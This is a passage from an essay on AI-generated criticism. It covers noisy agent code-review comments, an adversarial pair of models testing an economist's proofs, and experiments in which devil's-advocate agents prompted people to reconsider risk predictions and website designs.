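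A filter trained this way learns which warnings developers act on, and those are not always the correct ones. If a team habitually ignores warnings about a rare security problem, the filter will learn to hide them. Separating rejections by reason would help, because a team could then suppress false alarms and style complaints while still seeing serious faults that people tend to put off.

Noise may also affect whether people finish reviewing a change. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) looked at 98 closed pull requests that only agents had reviewed. In 60.2% of them, at most 30% of the comments were useful. The study concludes that poor comments contributed to developers abandoning the changes, but establishing this would require a similar count for merged changes.

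### An economist and an adversarial model

Sorting objections to a mathematical proof can take much more expertise than sorting comments on code. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes using an adversarial pair of models to work out how to design payments that discourage people from manipulating university grades, a problem in economic theory. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, tried to refute them. Koren sorted the objections, while simulations tested the formulas on random cases.

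The pair caught three of its own false claims. One was that the payments would balance, so the scheme would need no outside funding. A classic theorem rules this out for any scheme that is efficient and makes honesty each participant's best strategy. Someone who receives an objection to such a claim has to know the theorem, check whether the scheme meets its conditions, and decide whether to drop or weaken the claim.

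A second method used a team of agents with a reviewer that had to approve each result. The reviewer rejected a plan to reward honest grading by comparing each grader's report with a statistic, because the statistic had no connection to what the grader had seen. Suppose graders earn more the closer their reports are to a number that averages 70 regardless of the quality of the work. A grader who has read an essay worth 90 still does best by reporting 70, so the scheme rewards a constant answer. This is a good objection because a person can confirm it with a short calculation.

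Koren still labels the surviving results unverified. As with code, a few failed attempts to break a claim don't show that it holds in every case. Suppose 30% of a model's claims are false and the attacker misses 40% of those. Even if the attacker never rejects a true claim, about one in seven surviving claims is false (0.12 / 0.82).

A proof checker such as Lean could determine whether each step follows, but Koren notes that economists don't yet routinely write their theories in a form such programs can check. A polished appearance is a poor substitute for that check, since the most polished of Koren's three outputs came from a single model working alone, with no adversary or numerical check. The comparison covers one problem, one pair of models and one user, so it can show that these failures happen but not how often.

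### Effects on people's own judgement

A person can sort objections well without becoming a better judge of the original question. A study can only show whether criticism improves judgement if it compares people's decisions with the right answers, and few of the studies of design or code review do this.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* describes an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues (2024) added a language model as devil's advocate to groups making risk predictions. When the model challenged the groups' conclusions, people examined the information more carefully without losing track of the task. Decisions improved under some conditions but not all. Because risk predictions can be scored, the results are evidence about people's judgement and not just about how they felt.

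The same paper reports a new experiment, from August 2026, with 45 design students. Each student drafted a redesign of a city website for reporting problems such as potholes, then spent about 15 minutes on one of three activities before revising the draft:

- reflecting on the design alone
- working through written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected
- responding to an antagonistic agent based on GPT-4.1, which raised two sets of four objections on behalf of those people.

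| Average per student | Reflection alone | Written steps | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

The agent's objections led to specific changes. One student had planned a chatbot that would resolve all questions online. After the agent objected that some older people don't use computers or smartphones, the student changed the chatbot to record information and pass the conversation to the city's call centre.

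The written steps are a useful control because they contained much the same instructions as the agent's prompt. Students who used the agent and students who used the written steps both edited significantly more than those who reflected alone, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. Their average ratings for reconsideration were identical. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a list of questions, which is easy to provide.

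The experiment measured edits and willingness to reconsider, but did not independently assess whether the designs improved. Students attached 125 labels to the agent's objections. Half were "useful" and about a quarter were "not useful", but these labels only measure the students' satisfaction. An edit made in response to an objection can make a design worse, especially when the objection comes from an imagined resident.

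The students' confidence about future public design work didn't differ significantly between the groups. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 5.53 after reflection, 5.00 after the written steps and 5.60 after the agent. Some students said they felt more confident because the agent had "tested" their ideas. The researchers warn against treating this as validation, since the agent can't show how many real residents share a concern or how much it matters to them.

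Accuracy and confidence can also move in opposite directions, as they did for the debate judges who heard a single adviser. Neither that result nor the one for contractors using CriticGPT's critiques is a direct measure of reliance. Measuring reliance would require counting how often people follow correct objections and how often they follow false ones. A reader who accepts every objection, including the false ones, may report the same confidence as one who dismisses them all, including the correct ones.
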